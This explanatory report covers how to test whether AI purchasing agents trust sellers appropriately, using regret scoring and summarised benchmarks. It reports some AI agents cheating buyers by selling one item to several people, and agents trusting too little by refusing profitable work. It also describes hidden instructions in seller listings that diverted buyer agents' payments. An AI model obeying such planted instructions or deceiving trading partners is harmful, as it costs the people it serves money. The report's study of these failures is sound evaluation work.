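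Suppose an agent must decide whether to pay a seller a $50 advance for a job. The firm gains $5 if the seller does the work and loses the $50 if the seller doesn't. At a failure rate of 5%, paying is worth 0.95 × $5 − 0.05 × $50 = $2.25 on average, so an agent that refuses forgoes that amount by trusting too little. At 20%, paying loses $6 on average, so an agent that pays trusts too much. Both amounts are regret, the gap in expected value between the best choice and the agent's choice, given the same evidence.

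Regret does not depend on how the job turned out. A test that scored only outcomes would usually reward an agent for hiring a seller that fails 20% of the time, because most of that seller's jobs succeed. Even three such jobs in a row would all succeed about 51% of the time. The test would also penalise an agent that paid a reliable seller and was unlucky.

An agent has to infer a seller's failure rate from the seller's record. Suppose half of all sellers fail on 5% of jobs and half on 20%, and nothing else distinguishes them. A new seller has an expected failure rate of 12.5%, which is above the 9.1% at which the advance breaks even. Each clean job makes it more likely that the seller is reliable. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the expected rate falls below 9.1% after six clean jobs, or after 14 clean jobs if the seller has also failed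 once.

After one failure, this seller should therefore have to complete eight more clean jobs. An agent that never hires the seller again overreacts, and one that asks for only one extra job underreacts. A test that checked only whether the agent became more cautious after a failure would pass both agents.

### Scenarios with a computed best choice

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, measured regret directly. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a language model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row. Depending on the scenario, the model can delegate, test the partner, help it or pay for a substitute. The prompt gives every cost and every probability of failure, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each point. The expected total cost of action *a* after history *h* is

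*Q*(*h*, *a*) = *c*(*h*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*) × *V*(*h*, *a*, *o*).

Here *c* is the expected immediate cost, and the sum covers each piece of feedback *o* that the action could produce. *V* is the expected cost of the remaining steps if the model makes the best choices from then on. The regret is *Q* for the chosen action minus the lowest *Q* among the available actions.

In one scenario, a partner can do a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a larger job of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being strong. A strong partner succeeds nine times in ten, and a weak one three times in ten. Failure costs 4 units on the first job, 8 on the second and 12 on the third. A backup that never fails costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 units for the same jobs, but using it reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software update may change the partner's ability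 at X.

Delegating the first job costs 1.12 units on average, less than using the backup, and the result helps with the third decision. If the first job succeeds, delegating the third costs 3.18 on average, less than the backup's 3.5. If the first job fails, delegating the third costs 5.88 on average. Over all three jobs, the expected cost is 6.63 if the model delegates first and 7.54 if it starts with the backup. The regret of starting with the backup is 0.91, of which 0.23 is the value of the information it gives up. The result of the Y job should not affect the third decision, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

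Chu and Huang tested seven models. The table gives regret as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst available actions. The last two columns cover 74 scenarios in which the model could pay to test one of two partners before starting work.

| Model | All three steps right | Average regret | Needless tests bought, out of 32 | Useful tests skipped, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
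| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 5 |

Counting right answers and measuring regret give different rankings. Gemini got more scenarios entirely right than DeepSeek, but its average regret was about three times as high. DeepSeek and Qwen also lost marks for unreadable answers, which ended a scenario early.

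#### Tests that cost more than they save

A test is worth buying only if its result could change a later decision and the expected saving exceeds the fee. In one scenario, an archive team could test a junior source for 0.30 units. The result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, so buying the test raised the expected total cost by about 0.25, from 10.01 to 10.26. Six of the seven models bought it. Gemini's test came back positive and its later choices were all correct, so its final result didn't show that buying the test had been a mistake.

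In 17 of the 32 scenarios where testing was needless, neither test could reduce later costs. Sonnet still bought a test in 15 of those 17, and Gemini in 12. The garden firm would make the same mistake if it paid $20 to try out a seller it was going to hire regardless of the result. If the trial had a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $60 loss, it would be worth $6.

Some models that paid for useless tests also missed evidence that required no separate test. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more than the alternative but revealed more about the partner. For example, a model could follow one adviser's route at an expected immediate cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes for 1.837. Reserving both saved 0.023 at first but raised the expected total cost from 8.681 to 9.282, because it did not reveal which adviser had been right. Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14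 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku chose it in all 15. In matching versions of seven of these scenarios, the model could buy the same kind of evidence as an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought it every time. How often an agent pays for checks is therefore a poor measure of its calibration.

#### Reacting by the wrong amount

In a separate test, Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories. The best choice differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice in both histories in only 31 of the 36.

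In one pair, which involved contracts, the best choice after a successful job was to keep the default contract. The best choice after a failure was to switch to a more expensive contract that rewarded performance. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed contract, which gave even more protection, after the failure. Both correctly chose more protection after the failure than after the success, but they paid for too much each time.

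Giving the models the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden state did not fix this kind of error. In 24 scenarios with those probabilities supplied, Haiku corrected six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones, and Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. These models had trouble turning beliefs into decisions, which a better risk score would not solve.

The benchmark is also easier than real delegation in one respect, because the prompt includes how reliable the partner is likely to be. A high score shows that a model can decide well when given the odds, but a purchasing agent usually has to estimate them from a short and partly false record.

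### How trust builds and breaks

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied what models do when they have to learn about a partner over many games. Four agents try to escape from a room by combining the answers to four arithmetic puzzles into a password. Three run the model under test, and the researcher scripts the fourth's answers. Each agent sees only its own puzzle and can pay one of its four coins to check another agent's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If no agent submits a password in a round, the game eliminates one at random. If the escape succeeds, the surviving agents keep their remaining coins.

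Paying to check a teammate is a sign of distrust, but some models check a lot no matter who they work with. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, and measured trust as the drop in checking from this baseline.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a teammate that is always right | With a teammate that failed only in the first game |
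|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models checked roughly 60% to 85% less when the scripted teammate was reliable. GPT-5.4 mini checked somewhat less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. One early failure eliminated the whole reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though ten correct games followed, but it did not change how much Sonnet checked.

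When the teammate was right for three games and then failed twice, Opus's checks rose to 2.5 a game and Sonnet's to 2.9. The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After an early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 7% in the baseline. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks more evenly across the team, which would be wasteful for a firm whose other suppliers had done nothing wrong.

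The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit, compared with 24% when the same two failures were four games apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. An agent that assumed a constant failure rate would treat both patterns alike. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the average for the separated failures includes three games played before the second failure. Clustered failures can also be a sign of a real problem, such as a faulty update.

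#### When checking too much is fatal

Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly because it trusted too little. In the games with failures, it made 5.6 checks a game and 44% of its agents survived. Of those that died, 99% died because nobody had submitted a password and 1% because they had submitted a wrong one. GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks a game and 84% of its agents survived.

The game has a harsh penalty for delay, so these survival rates would not apply to a firm that can wait a day. The best policy also depended on how often the teammate failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept an average of 3.79 coins with a reliable teammate but only 1.92 after two early failures. Sonnet kept fewer with the reliable teammate, 3.08, but more after the failures, 2.71.

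Chen did not calculate a best policy for this game, so the results show how much each model's trust changed, but not whether it changed by the right amount. The samples were also small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the reliable teammate.

### Why trust games say little about delegation

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, also used the trust game, asking 20 language models what share of the tripled money the second player would return. They fed each model's answers back to it as new examples until the answers settled, a method meant to reveal the model's starting assumptions.

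People return 37.2% of the tripled money on average, so a dollar sent brings back about $1.12. GPT-4.1's answers came closest to the human pattern, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were lower on average. Small differences matter because a player who cares only about money should send nothing if they expect less than a third back. But each model was prompted to imagine it was an economist predicting how experimental subjects behave, so its answers are poor evidence of what it would entrust to a seller.

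Models' reports of their own trust are no better a guide. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures: a psychological questionnaire, investment games, and how easily one model could persuade another. Stated trust was either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated with the behavioural measures. A few rounds of friendly conversation raised the faith that GPT-4o reported in its partner and made the models easier to persuade with the same arguments. A firm should therefore not assess its purchasing agent by asking how much it trusts a seller.

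The stakes also changed the results. Before any friendly conversation, Gemini 2.0's trust score in the investment games was 58% of the maximum at low stakes but 33% at high stakes. The money was imaginary, and the standard game has no contract, escrow or track record. A large transfer could reflect generosity, indifference to play money, or familiarity with published experiments, none of which helps predict whether the agent would pay a $200 advance to an unknown seller.

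Games help show how a counterpart responds to incentives. In Zhu, Lin and colleagues' *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents could give up some of their own payoff to help a partner they would never meet again. When nobody else could learn what they had done, a purely self-interested agent had no reason to help. GPT-4o mini still helped 36% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1's chat model never did. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed incentives more closely, helping when a good reputation would benefit them later and stopping when it wouldn't. A reasoning model that behaves well while its owner expects more business may therefore behave differently on the last job.

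### Markets in which agents trade with each other

Simulated markets come closer to real delegation because agents have to find a counterpart, agree terms and pay.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, customers' agents bought meals and building work from businesses' agents. The leading models chose well when the search tool gave them the three best matches. When it gave them 100 results instead, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

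The agents also rarely compared offers. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. A purchasing agent with this habit would favour the fastest seller, regardless of the other sellers' records.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses lie in their descriptions, with invented awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of these tactics. Hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Nothing carried over from one purchase to the next, so the agents could not learn from a bad one.

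*BazaarBench*, published in October 2026, adds that memory. *BazaarBench* ran second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then let each of five models control 20 of the agents for another week. Each model played that week under three sets of instructions:

| Instructions to the 20 agents | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: trade honestly and protect private data | 15% of the tested sellers' agreed sales completed although the item was unavailable or worse than described |
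| Ordinary, plus sales targets and deadlines | Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107 |
| Ordinary, plus orders to exploit other traders | The 15% rose to 33%, and to 55% for GPT-5.4 |

All five models promised the same item to more than one buyer even under ordinary instructions, so a delegator cannot assume that only agents with dishonest owners do this.

Both sides confirmed 86% of agreed sales as complete under ordinary instructions and 83% under orders to exploit, so completion rates alone would have revealed little of the cheating. The tested agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 under orders to exploit, mostly from goods the sellers had never held. When the researchers assumed that buyers who inspected an item would notice the problem and refuse it, almost all the profit from cheating disappeared, with average earnings of $17.65 without orders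 to exploit and $18.18 with them.

Reputation alone had less effect. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents buy and sell repairs that the buyer could not evaluate. A large repair cost the seller 6 units and a small one cost 2. Half of the buyers needed the large repair, and a solved problem was worth 10 units to them. In one version, buyers could see which repair they had received. A seller charging 7 for the large repair and 3 for the small one earned 1 unit either way, so it had no reason to choose the wrong repair. A seller charging 6 and 3 looked cheaper but earned a profit only on the small repair. Its best strategy would be to give everyone the small repair, which would reduce a buyer's average benefit after paying from 5 units to 2.

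GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked at the price level and ignored what the prices implied about the seller's incentives. Fraud persisted over 16 rounds unless the researchers told the sellers to care about others. Letting buyers recognise a seller they had used before had small and inconsistent effects. In single-round markets, a rule that forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem led every buyer to take part.

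*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o sellers could see a product's quality and buyers could not. Sellers exploited the weaknesses of a system based only on ratings. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit. A buyer could pay a fee to challenge the claim and would win the deposit if the claim was false.

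Unlike all of these markets, which simulated the goods and the money, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones. Agents for 69 employees negotiated 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their users for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel trial runs, some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. The employees rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so a user's satisfaction is a poor test of an agent's judgement. The experiment did not test trust under threat, because the traders were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods.

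### A test the garden firm can run

The firm can combine the computed choices of Chu and Huang with the long histories of Chen:

1. Write down the reference policy, which gives the best choice for each record the agent might see. People's approval decisions are not a safe substitute, since testers of Claude Code missed most of the dangerous commands.
2. Script counterparts whose failure rates and tricks the firm controls.
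3. Run the agent with play money, using the same messages and payment tools as in real work. An agent that can tell the money is fake may behave differently.
4. Score every decision by its regret, with separate totals for too much trust and too little.
5. Compare the failure rates the agent predicted with those that occurred.
6. Repeat with small sums of real money, under a cap the firm can afford to lose.

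Under the reference policy, the agent should pay the $50 advance to a seller with no failures after six clean jobs, but not after five. This policy ignores what the agent would learn from the job itself, so a fuller calculation might justify paying after fewer clean jobs.

The scripted counterparts should include honest sellers as well as bad ones, because an agent that refuses everybody would otherwise get a perfect score:

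| Counterpart | What it does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest newcomer | Has no record and rarely fails | Offer a small job |
| Careless seller | Fails on 20% of jobs | Withhold the advance as failures accumulate |
| Late cheat | Does 20 small jobs well, then keeps the first large advance | Never exceed the ceiling, however good the record |
| Changed seller | Keeps its name and ratings but announces a new model | Go back to trial jobs |
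| Returning cheat | Steals, then comes back under a new name | Treat it as a newcomer, or refuse it if something links the two names |

The last two tests are fair only if the agent has some evidence of the change. If a seller secretly replaces its model, even a perfect agent will trust it for a while, and the agent's regret will be zero.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, show how to test whether an agent uses a counterpart's record at all. They trained small models alongside two advisers, one always right and the other always wrong, and then swapped the advisers' behaviour. A model that relied on the advisers' records should have done much worse after the swap. When Qwen 2.5-3B could read the advisers' reasoning, its accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% after the swap, so it had hardly used the records. It still relied heavily on the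 advisers' current answers, since its accuracy dropped to 48.7% when both were wrong.

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) proposes a market experiment that would randomly give sellers permanent or replaceable identities, and short or long horizons. The garden firm could vary both to see whether its agent entrusts less to a seller that can easily change its name or is about to leave.

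#### Keeping two scores

Suppose the firm tests two agents with 50 requests for the $50 advance. In 25 of them, the seller has 12 clean jobs, and paying gains the firm $1.32 on average. In the other 25, the seller has only two clean jobs, and paying loses the firm $1.17 on average.

| | Cautious agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused from sellers with 12 clean jobs | 16 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
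| Advances paid to sellers with two clean jobs | 0 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Cost of trusting too little | $21 | $0 |
| Cost of trusting too much | $0 | $21 |

The agents would have the same total, but they need opposite corrections. The firm's accounts would typically show the eager agent losing two advances, or $100, and earning $80 on the other 16. They would show no losses for the cautious agent, so without the test the firm might never notice the jobs that agent had missed.

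#### Checking the agent's risk estimates

Suppose the agent rated 100 jobs as having a 2% risk of failure, and five of them failed. If success gains 10% and failure loses everything entrusted, Kelly's formula sets a limit of 78% of the budget at a 2% risk but only 45% at 5%. If the true risk is 5%, entrusting 78% each time shrinks the budget by about 0.4% a job in the long run, while entrusting 45% grows it by about 1.2%. At those rates, after 50 jobs the budget would be about a fifth smaller instead of 80% larger.

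Overestimating the risk is less dangerous than underestimating it, but still expensive. If the agent entrusts 45% of its budget because it believes the risk is 5%, and the true risk is 2%, its budget grows by about 3.2% a job instead of the 4.4% it could reach with a correct estimate.

The firm should not adjust the agent after only a few failures. If the true risk is 2%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 jobs is one in three, and the chance of at least five in 100 is 5%. Ten failures in 200 jobs would be much stronger evidence, because a 2% risk would produce that many less than 1% of the time. The firm can use the lower share while it collects this evidence.

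### What the published tests leave out

None of these tests has an agent set a dollar limit for a counterpart with a long, partly false record and then compares that limit with a computed best amount. Chu and Huang compute the best choice, but only over three steps with stated odds. Chen follows a teammate for 11 games, but the teammate's failures follow a fixed script. Trust games let players choose an amount but give them little evidence to base it on.

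The cheats in these tests are also simpler than real ones could be. Researchers told the dishonest sellers in *BazaarBench* to exploit other traders, and the sellers had a week to do it. A real seller could wait for months, buy an old identity or pass the work to an unknown subcontractor. The firm can script attacks like these, but only ones it thinks of.

Non-monetary losses are even harder to test. *BazaarBench* counts how often agents reveal personal details, but calculating regret requires a dollar value for each leak, and the garden firm has no sound way to value its customer list. The firm can test whether the purchasing agent ever sends the list to an unapproved recipient, but not whether the agent correctly weighs the risk of a leak against a $300 job.
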